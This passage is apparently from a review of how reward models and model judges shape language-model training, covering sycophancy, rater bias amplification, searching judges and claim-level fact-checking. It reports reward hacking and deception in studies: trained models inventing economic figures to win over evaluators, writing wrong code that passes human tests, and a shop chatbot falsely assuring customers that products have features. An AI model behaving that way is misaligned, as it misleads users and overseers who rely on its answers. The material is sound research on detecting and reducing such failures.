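A real reward model may have only one vote on a pair, so it has to learn from patterns across many similar pairs. What it learns can differ by subject. Suppose the 20% is an average over famous bridges, where every rater spots a wrong date, and obscure ones, where no rater does. A reward model that can distinguish the two groups will penalise confident errors about famous bridges and reward them about obscure ones.

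Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the same problem for whole groups of answers. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they compared answers that agree with the user against answers that correct the mistake. They assumed unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters accurately, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer them, averaged over all such pairs, are positive. A few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement in this average, so knowing which side wins more often is not always enough to predict which gets the higher reward.

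### How training enlarges a small lead

A lead of 0.32 sounds harmless. Its effect depends on $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting model. The training objective has a known ideal solution, in which the policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For two answers this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

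With $\beta=1$, a policy that started by giving the two footbridge answers equally often would end up giving the wrong one 58% of the time, matching the raters' votes. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the wrong answer would rise by a factor of about 25, bringing its share to 96%. The table shows the result for other shares of attentive raters, again with $\beta=0.1$ and an even start.

| Raters who notice the error | Votes for the wrong answer | Wrong answer's lead in reward | Wrong answer's share after ideal training |
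|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 70% | +0.85 | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 58% | +0.32 | 96% |
| One third | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 80% | 22% | −1.27 | under 0.01% |

Real training only approximates this solution, but the table shows why checking can matter so much. Raising the share of attentive raters from 20% to 50% changes the vote by 18 percentage points and almost completely reverses what the policy learns.

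The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If that model gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time, the same 25-fold increase in the odds brings the rate to about 20%. Shapira and colleagues show that the change shrinks toward zero when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer. They also warn that average rewards can be misleading when $\beta$ is small, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards may dominate the result.

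They tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

They then generated several new answers to each prompt with an ordinary chat model and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called *best-of-N*. Where the reward had favoured agreement, choosing from more answers made agreement more common, which moved answers away from the truth. On the remaining prompts, it made correction more common.

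### Answers that agree with the user

Agreeing with a user's mistaken view is a form of *sycophancy*, in which a model seeks approval in ways its developers don't want. The best-known study of its origins is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views, and then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices.

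Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose truthful answers, but they were also more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching those beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of what raters chose. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether a preference model (another name for a reward model) would score agreement above truth, using 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The preference model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2 then scored a truthful answer and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time. When the truthful answer explained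 the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% is high partly because the agreeing answers were compared with bare corrections, which tell the user very little. The agreeing answers were also unusually strong, because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and picked the one that a similar preference model scored highest. The "hardest" misconceptions were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so any scorer with similar knowledge would probably do poorly on them.

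People also sometimes preferred the agreeing answer. Five crowd workers compared each agreeing answer with a truthful one that explained the error. The workers were not the users who held the misconception, and they had no internet access. They tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. If they had nearly always chosen it, training the preference model on more of their verdicts could have corrected it.

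The researchers then used the preference model to select from 4,096 answers by a model they had instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer failed to correct the user about 75% of the time, whereas the figure would have been about 25% with an ideal scorer that always favoured truthful answers. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the preference model did not select it.

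The evidence from training is more mixed. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to users' tastes and repeat their mistakes. But it was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have caused some of the sycophancy. And when the researchers used the preference model to select answers from a model they had not told to be sycophantic, some kinds of sycophancy became less common.

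A larger retest found that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than simple flattery would suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. A language model identified the claims users had made, judged whether they were valid, and scored how far each answer agreed with them.

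| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed with the user equally. The difference was often largest where the user was right. In Anthropic's data, it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena showed the reverse, with a difference of 23.4 points for those invalid claims. In Community Alignment, which Meta built with raters in five countries to study diverse values, raters slightly preferred answers that agreed less with such claims.

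A small difference in the data can still matter after training. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the comparisons in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, close to the wrong answer's 58% in the footbridge example. These are raw counts, so the more agreeable answers may have been better in other ways, and in many cases they were accurate because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when agreeable answers win for good reasons, such data could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

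### Training that raised approval but not correctness

For their direct tests, Sharma and colleagues used a model they had told to be sycophantic. Wen and colleagues ran three experiments, including the one on stories introduced in the first section, to find out whether a model would learn to mislead people without being asked to.

Two of the experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers reduced each question to two options, and Llama 2 had to choose one and argue for it. The reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments in one experiment and from votes on Chatbot Arena in the other.

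In the third experiment, a different model wrote programs. The training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward was meant to imitate people, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

The researchers then recruited people to evaluate 250 questions per task, without telling them whether the answers came from before or after training. For the passages, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programs, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

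| Experiment | Change in approval, points | Wrong verdicts | False approvals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passages, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point drop under the Chatbot Arena reward model. False approvals are wrong answers that people accepted, counted only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. After training with the specialised reward model, people's verdicts on the passages were wrong more than half the time.

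A 5,000-token passage takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read, so people who had three minutes relied heavily on the model's argument. The model already invented evidence before training, but that evidence was often irrelevant, and after training it supported the model's answers better. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test that people wrote for them.

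The researchers also trained control models with a reward for correct answers. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than with the imperfect reward. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### The dispute over the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute that the training was typical. Their critique on ICLR Blogposts identifies problems in all three experiments. In both passage experiments, the reward model scored answers without being given the passage. The specialised reward model was also trained without the passages.

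The code had also cut the policy's input to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. When neither a model nor its scorer can usually find the answer, the model has little to gain from anything except a better argument. The critics first suspected a problem when they re-ran the original code and the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The code for the programming experiment truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, so the programs could be hard to read for a reason unrelated to human approval. The critics did not retrain the programming model to test this.

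The two sides disagree about whether the missing text was a mistake. According to the ICLR Blogposts critique, the original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because people evaluating answers in practice don't have full information either. Their lead author added that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full stories either. The critics answer that those judges had other help, and that the original paper mentions none of these limits.

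A reader of Wen and colleagues' paper could have discovered part of the problem, but only by looking hard. An appendix table lists the specialised reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. The table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, but it does not show that the code shortened the text.

The corrected run, in which accuracy rose and the reward hacking disappeared, used the Chatbot Arena reward model. Besides restoring the passages, which gave the reward model the evidence, the critics replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. They also helped the reward model check the answer by prompting it to decide whether the answer was correct and marking in the prompt which quotations matched the passage word for word.

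The result makes the original paper much weaker evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. It is less informative about cases where the scorer really can't check an answer, which are common with factual questions. The older model or its prompting must also have contributed to the original result, because the reward hacking did not return when the critics withheld the passages again.

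Chandna, Fluri and Carroll call it "clearly true" that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. They consider the evidence weaker for feedback from paid raters. They think the risk is plausible for future models, but that the original experiment probably exaggerated its size.

### Tests in which the policy knows the facts

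A fairer test would give the policy the facts it needs and withhold them only from the raters. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulated shop. A chatbot could see a table of three products and their features, though the table occasionally left a feature unspecified. The customer could see at most the prices and had to ask about everything else. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model than the chatbot, played both the customer and the rater, and its comparisons of pairs of conversations were used to train a reward model.

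The researchers measured what the customer got. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. During training, satisfaction ratings rose steadily while the average outcome score fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models had 8K resolution, when neither did.

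But ratings and outcomes improved together when the rater first saw how a simulated purchase had turned out and then compared the conversations. This fits the footbridge example, since the rater was the same model with more information about which advice had been good.

In *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up that counted the chatbot's false claims, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at the cheapest of the three products. They varied the information the chatbot had about the feature the customer wanted, then recorded how often it said the product had that feature.

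| What the chatbot knew | Said yes before training | Said yes after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The table does not specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made both true and false assurances more common, but the false ones increased far more. The chatbot apparently still had the correct information. The researchers estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims matched those beliefs less closely after training.

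These experiments avoid the main flaw that critics found in how Wen and colleagues trained their policy, because the chatbot could always have told the truth, even if that meant saying it didn't know. But the raters were simulated, another language model classified the claims, and the chatbots were small models that are now old. The shop setting also gave the chatbot an unusually strong incentive to lie, since customers hope to hear about a cheap product with the right feature.

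Approval can also rise without accuracy when a model judge replaces the raters. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school mathematics problems without showing its reasoning and trained it on its own verdicts about those answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%.

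## Model judges with and without sources

Developers often replace human raters with a model judge because it is faster and cheaper. The judge can use only its prompt and what it learned in training, so the prompt's contents largely determine which errors it can find.

### What a judge prompt contains

The prompts in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by Badshah and colleagues, are a simple example. They tell the model to act as an impartial judge and decide, "using your own knowledge", whether an answer is correct. They ask for True or False with a brief explanation, and show the format with an example about the capital of France. The question and answer come after these instructions. For a judge with search results, the prompt also lists web pages, each with a title, a short extract (a *snippet*) and an address. The judge should choose True if the results support the answer, False if they contradict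 it, and otherwise use its best judgement.

Other prompts ask for a score from 1 to 5, or ask which of two answers is better. Some include a rubric (a list of criteria) or a *reference answer* (an answer already known to be good). Kumar and colleagues note that judges built to check answers against retrieved documents receive those documents. But standard templates have no place for other material the answer should respect, such as the developer's standing instructions to the assistant.

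The house-extension case from the first section shows why a cleverer judge can't make up for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues imagine two versions of it, with exactly the same question and reply. In one, the retrieved passages contain no prices, so the assistant was right to reply that it could not estimate the cost. In the other, which is what really happened, a passage gives a price per square foot, so the reply is wrong. A judge that sees only the question and the reply can't tell the two versions apart.

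A judge that sees only the question and the reply will therefore reject the reply equally often in both versions. Call that share $f$. The judge catches a share $f$ of the wrong replies and accepts a share $1-f$ of the right ones. The average of these two shares is its *balanced accuracy*:

$$\tfrac12\big[f+(1-f)\big]=\tfrac12$$

This is no better than tossing a coin, and it holds for any $f$, whether the judge is lenient or suspicious. In practice a judge usually has a little more information, because a wrong answer may contain an odd detail or contradict something the judge remembers. Experiments are needed to measure how far these clues lift a judge above 0.5.

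### How much the source adds

Kumar and colleagues gave each judge the same items and instructions twice, once with the source and once without. Their clearest test used 1,100 claims from eleven existing datasets, in which people had labelled whether a document supported each claim. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much to run as Flash.

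The three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The document raised accuracy by about 0.2, while accuracy differed between judges by only about 0.02. The document helped on all eleven datasets.

The labels record whether the document supports a claim, so a judge without the document could lose marks for accepting a true claim that the document does not mention. This probably exaggerates the gap somewhat if the goal is to find false statements. But a second test, which used errors that people had marked in the answers of assistants that retrieve documents, also favored the judge with sources. Opus without the passages scored 0.217 and Flash with them scored 0.336 on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged text that was wrong.

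In the house-extension case, the judge without the source was too lenient, but on news summaries, Flash was too strict without the article. It flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones. Both failures are a problem for training because only differences in score affect the policy, and a judge that accepts or rejects nearly everything gives true and false answers similar scores.

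#### Reference answers and wrong documents

The extra material has to match the question. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a document for a different question, its false complaints per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9. With the correct document, they fell to 7.5.

A reference answer can also make a judge less accurate. On the news summaries, balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the article alone, but 0.618 when the judge also saw a good human-written summary. With that summary and no article, accuracy was 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 with neither. A good summary leaves out most of the article, so the judge probably rejected accurate sentences because the reference did not contain them.

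References worked well on questions with one correct answer, where a judge scored 0.645 with no extra material, 0.852 with a relevant background text and 0.919 with the correct answer as a reference. For open-ended answers, a single reference is a poor substitute for the source because it shows only one of many good ways to answer.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the judge with only the three source sentences closest in content to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, but wrongly flagged slightly more claims.

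#### How far to trust these results

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, who did this work at the company Hosho, wrote down predictions with numerical thresholds before running the experiments. For 50 of the 81 predictions they tested, the result went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met their threshold. When they predicted that the source would help, most of those predictions held up. Their attempts to use information theory to predict which individual items would benefit mostly failed. The record of predictions is in a private repository, so outsiders can't check when the researchers made them.

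One of the paper's estimates of how much a source helps a judge also depends heavily on the scoring method. The researchers counted the marked errors a judge had found by matching its written complaints to the marks. With a generous matching rule, the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. With a strict rule based on quoted text, it found 95% without the source and 92% with it. The test with 1,100 claims avoids this problem because each judge only labelled claims as supported or not.

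### When a system acts on the judge's report

Judges often do more than score. Some systems send the judge's complaints back to the model that wrote the answer and tell it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task:

- following instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or keywords
- answering factual questions
- solving arithmetic problems

The feedback judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and small open models wrote and revised the answers. An automatic checker, rather than another judge, scored the revisions. For comparison, the researchers also had the models revise without a report and, separately, with reports from a checker that had exact information on which answers or requirements had failed.

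| After one revision | Requirements met | Questions correct | Arithmetic correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The biggest loss was in following instructions. After reports from the judge without the source, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken with no report. On a smaller set of responses, the share of requirements met fell over three rounds from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%.

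This test was unusually harsh because the judge saw only the response, not the instruction it was meant to follow. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's request without its requirements about format, length and wording, as if these were in the developer's standing instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, to 13.9 points below the result with no report.

The factual questions come closest to how people usually use a judge, because the judge saw the question and answer and lacked only the background text. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points when the model revised after the judge's reports, but it also fell by 3.0 points when the model was told to revise without a report, so the reports themselves may have done no harm. The arithmetic results show that revision alone can do harm, since the model spoiled 69 of its 265 correct solutions when it revised without a report.

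Access to the background text wasn't always enough to make a judge's reports useful. With it, reports from Flash improved accuracy on the factual questions by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance, while reports from Claude Haiku 4.5 improved it by 15.7 points.

These experiments changed individual answers but not the models' weights, so they are only indirect evidence about training. They do show that acting on a wrong complaint does harm. In training, the equivalent is giving a correct answer a low score.

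### How a searching judge works

In many settings, nobody has the right document ready, so the judge has to find it. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that searches the web in several rounds. Such a judge might, for example, look up when the Calder Lane footbridge opened to check an answer of 1911.

1. The model writes a search query from the question alone, such as "Calder Lane footbridge opening date". Leaving out the answer keeps the first search from assuming that 1911 is right.
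2. A search engine returns up to three results, each with a title, snippet and address. The model condenses them into a short summary of the evidence.
3. The model compares the summary with the answer and notes whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. It also notes what is missing. If the results mention only the bridge's designer, the next query might look for newspaper reports of the opening.
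4. After three rounds, the model reads all its queries, summaries and notes, then gives a verdict of True or False with a reason.

To test SAGE, three graduate researchers who could see reference answers marked answers to two sets of questions, one with many ambiguous questions and one that required combining several facts. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers. The table gives the judge's agreement with the researchers' majority verdict on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

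| Method | Ambiguous questions | Questions combining facts |
|---|---:|---:|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, results read directly | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One round of the full process | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search accounted for about half of the improvement on the ambiguous questions and more than half on the others. The rest came from summarising, comparing and searching again. A fourth round made results worse, apparently because the extra material was repetitive or irrelevant.

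Without search, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. One answer credited Erica Campbell with singing the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*. Judges working from memory accepted this, but SAGE found sources naming Melonie Daniels. On a set of trivia questions, where a judge is more likely to have the answer in memory, search helped little. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging the answers of three models, did slightly worse with SAGE on two of them and slightly better on the third.

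#### Where the steps go wrong

Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority. In 32 cases, the evidence was accurate but the model misread it or reasoned badly. In another 23, the model searched for the wrong thing because it had misunderstood the question. Incomplete evidence explained 15 cases. In 13 more, the evidence was unclear, and the model relied on its memory and invented a justification.

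SAGE also cannot weigh the reliability of a source. If several websites copied the date 1911 from the same tourist leaflet, SAGE would probably accept it. With a different search engine, agreement on the ambiguous questions after three rounds was 0.70 instead of 0.91.

Three rounds take ten calls to the language model and three searches. With GPT-4o-mini, they cost about $0.0043 per answer and took 26 seconds, compared with under two seconds for a judge that does not search. Checking every answer in a training run like that of Yin and colleagues, with 60 training rounds of 1,024 answers, would cost about $260. Price is therefore not much of an obstacle for short answers, but a biography with thirty separate facts would need far more searching.

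### Where tools helped and where they did not

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues at Apple and the University of Cambridge, 2025) describes a system that first decides whether a tool would help it compare two answers. It can check facts with web searches, run code, or use code to check mathematics. A language model then reads the tools' findings and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge.

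The researchers generated pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer of each pair. A GPT-4o judge with a very simple prompt picked the more accurate answer 63% of the time without the tools and 81% with them. With a more elaborate prompt, which among other things told the judge to write its own answer first, it reached 78% without the tools and 80% with them.

So a better prompt gave most of the benefit of searching. This is probably because GPT-4o had already learned many of the facts, and writing its own answer made it recall them before comparing. Writing an answer first would not help with a fact the judge had never learned, or with an answer that misrepresents a particular document. The researchers also collected judgements from non-experts, who picked the more accurate answer about 77% of the time when they did not call a tie.

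The tools made the largest difference on difficult programming problems. Each pair contained a correct solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Judges without tools chose the correct solution 26% to 42% of the time, worse than chance, possibly because they favoured code that resembled their own. When the judge with the elaborate prompt could run the code, its accuracy rose from 38% to 72%.

Elsewhere the results were less encouraging:

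- On school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time. The elaborate prompt without tools did better than all of them.
- On simple programming tasks, where ordinary GPT-4 judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%.
- On general conversation and safety questions, most judges lost a little accuracy, always less than 2%.

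Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the system's failures outside its intended tasks. In nine, it had chosen the wrong tool. For example, it sometimes checked facts when the better answer was the one that refused an unsafe request. In 18, the judge was wrong with or without tools.

#### Searching for legal precedents

Open web search did not help in one legal test. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) introduces a collection of everyday-language claims about US Supreme Court decisions. A model had to say whether past cases supported a claim, refuted it, or had once supported it but had since been overruled. It also had to name the relevant cases from a list in the prompt. On 500 test claims, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 60.0% of the time from memory and 57.4% with web search. With search, it also identified slightly fewer of the right cases.

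Putta and colleagues attribute the drop to search results that were noisy, only loosely relevant, or about cases not on the list. This is plausible, but the drop is 13 claims, which could easily be chance. Both results are also poor. The correct verdict was "supported" for 280 of the 500 claims, so a program that always gave that verdict would score 56%. The test shows that web search did not make a weak judge accurate, but it is much weaker evidence that searching does harm.

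A narrower search might work better. The researchers trained a small retrieval model to match everyday claims with summaries of Supreme Court cases. On average, the share of the right cases among its first five results rose from 54% to 79%. They did not test whether a model judge would give better verdicts after reading those results.

#### Facts that change

Search helped far more in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), which tested facts that go out of date. Search raised the models' accuracy on claim checks by 27 to 42 percentage points. Some of this gain reflects favourable conditions, because the researchers had added a page with the correct information to the search results. But models' memory is also weakest on facts that have changed since their training.

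When open models answered sports questions from snippets alone, 20.2% of their answers were out of date, compared with 2.1%, or one answer in 48, when they cited a page they had opened. The questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways, so opening the page may not explain the whole gap. Still, systems like SAGE, which read only snippets, could be relying on outdated information.

### Searching only when the judge is unsure

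Since a judge can often answer from memory, searching every time is wasteful. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues therefore let the judge search only when it was unsure. The DeepMind fact-checker measured its confidence by repeating each check, but this system needs only the probability $p$ that the judge assigns to the word True rather than False when it gives its verdict. Its uncertainty is

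$$U=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This is highest, about 0.69, when the judge gives True and False equal probability. It falls to 0.33 when the judge gives either answer a probability of 90%, and to 0.06 at 99%.

The judge first gives a verdict from memory, with uncertainty $U_1$. If $U_1$ is at or below a threshold $t_1$, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web, gives the judge the results, and asks again. It accepts the second verdict if the new uncertainty $U_2$ is at or below a second threshold $t_2$, and abstains if not.

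This saves searches, but it depends on the judge assigning low probabilities to its wrong verdicts. One verdict generated without sources called it "a well-documented fact" that Steve Carell voiced a surf guru in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, but search results showed that the actor was Johnny Depp. If the judge's probability for True had been as high as the wording suggests, the system would have accepted the verdict without searching.

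#### Choosing the thresholds

The thresholds have to keep such mistakes below a limit the user chooses, such as 20% of accepted verdicts. To set them, the researchers used about 1,000 answers whose correct verdicts they already knew. For any pair of thresholds, they could count how many verdicts the system would accept, $m$, and how many of those would be wrong, $w$.

The observed error rate $w/m$ might be low by luck, so they calculated a cautious upper limit $\bar R$ from

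$$P\big(\text{at most } w \text{ errors in } m \text{ verdicts}\mid \text{error rate } \bar R\big)=0.05$$

If the true error rate were as high as $\bar R$, an observed error rate this low would occur only 5% of the time. $\bar R$ is about 16.4% for 10 errors in 100 verdicts and about 11.7% for 100 errors in 1,000. The observed rate is 10% in both cases, but only the larger sample meets a 15% target. Among the pairs of thresholds that met the target, the researchers chose the one that let the system accept the most verdicts.

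The tests used four judges, two models to write the answers and four sets of questions, with each test repeated on 100 random splits of the data. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in every combination.

#### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical guarantee applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. For such a pair, there is at least a 95% chance that the true error rate is no higher than the calculated limit. But the researchers searched through as many as a million pairs and kept the best one, and among that many, some will look safe by luck.

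A standard correction divides the 5% risk among all the pairs. With a 20% error target, it reduced the share of answers the judge could rule on from 100% to 93% for trivia questions, and from 82% to 5% for questions drawn from real search queries. The researchers argue that the correction is much too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers, and that the true figure is closer to the uncorrected one. Their tests on held-out data support this, but the full guarantee does not apply to the 82% figure.

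Search results may also deserve less credit than they first appear to. In a control test, the researchers gave the judge the second prompt without search results. On questions that combined several facts, the judge could rule on 5% of the answers from memory alone, 57% with the second prompt but no results, and 74% with real results. Much of the increase therefore came from the different prompt or the second attempt. Search did raise the accuracy of the judge's verdicts on those questions from 58% to 76%, before any thresholds were applied.

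The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The answers used to set the thresholds are independent, and come from the same source as the answers the system will judge later.
- The labels on those answers are right. In this study, they came from another language model that compared each answer with reference answers.
- The task, the judge and the model that writes the answers stay the same.
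- Search results stay about as useful as they were when the researchers set the thresholds.

The researchers tested the last assumption by repeating their searches three months later. Many of the top results had changed, but the error rate stayed below the target on both sets of questions.

Training would break the third assumption. Badshah and colleagues, like the other teams that built searching judges, used theirs to evaluate finished answers, not to train a policy. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing toward what the judge rewards. If it learns to write errors that the judge confidently accepts, thresholds set on its earlier answers will let through too many of those errors. Developers would have to label new answers and reset the thresholds as training went on.

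They would also have to decide how to handle answers on which the judge abstains. Leaving these answers out of training would give the policy no feedback on claims that are hard to check, while scoring them as wrong would penalise true statements for which the search found no evidence.

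## Checking an answer claim by claim against retrieved documents

A searching judge like SAGE gives one verdict on one short answer, which works poorly for a biography with thirty facts, some right and some wrong. Even single sentences often have this problem. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. The usual solution is to split the answer into small claims, check each against documents, and count how many are supported.

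### A worked example

Suppose the policy writes a slightly longer life of the fictional Elin Marsh:

> Elin Marsh was a Yorkshire bridge engineer, born in 1874. She trained as a surveyor and built the Calder Lane footbridge, which opened in 1911. It is as graceful as a heron. She retired in 1932 and kept bees.

The bridge really opened in 1908. She did keep bees, but that isn't on any web page. The steps below follow one version of the method, VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024).

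1. A language model splits the text into short claims. "She retired in 1932 and kept bees" becomes two.
2. The model makes each claim stand alone. "She retired in 1932" is useless as a search query, so it becomes "Elin Marsh retired in 1932".
3. It leaves out anything that nobody could check, such as the comparison with a heron.
4. A search engine looks up each remaining claim and returns up to ten results.
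5. A language model reads the results and labels the claim.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Elin Marsh was a Yorkshire bridge engineer. | Supported |
| Elin Marsh was born in 1874. | Supported |
| Elin Marsh trained as a surveyor. | Supported |
| Elin Marsh built the Calder Lane footbridge. | Supported |
| The Calder Lane footbridge opened in 1911. | Not supported (a newspaper gives 1908) |
| Elin Marsh retired in 1932. | Supported |
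| Elin Marsh kept bees. | Not supported (nothing found) |

The last step is to count. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$, and a claim budget $K$ (the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer), the scores are

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

$P$ is *factual precision*, $R_K$ is recall, and $F_1@K$ is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either is low. If no claim is supported, $F_1@K$ is zero. Here $S=5$ and $T=7$, so with $K=10$, precision is 0.71, recall is 0.50 and $F_1@10$ is 0.59.

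Precision alone would favour very short answers. The answer "Elin Marsh was a bridge engineer" has a precision of 1, but its recall is 0.1 and its $F_1@10$ is 0.18.

The two measures also treat guesses differently. As long as $S$ is below $K$, $F_1@K$ simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$. Adding a claim to the example then raises expected $F_1@K$ if the claim has more than a 5 in 17 (29%) chance of being supported, but raises expected precision only if that chance is above 71%.

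The choice of $K$ matters a lot, since the same paragraph scores 0.83 with $K=5$ and 0.30 with $K=26$. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers they were comparing, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot conversations. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the models being compared could shift $F_1@K$ by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

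This kind of recall also measures only the quantity of facts. Checking whether an answer contains the right ones would require a list of them, which rarely exists for an open-ended question. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. It would still have perfect recall if it contained enough other facts. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects more broadly that a flat list of true-or-false checks cannot capture the order or grouping of facts.

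### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore came first, and its design suits biographies. It checks each claim against the person's Wikipedia article, so a claim like "His notable film credits include The Game" can be checked without replacing "His" with a name. People did the checking at first, at a cost of about $4 per biography, and ChatGPT scored 58% on the biographies it attempted. Min and colleagues then automated the process by giving a language model each claim with relevant Wikipedia passages and asking "True or False?"

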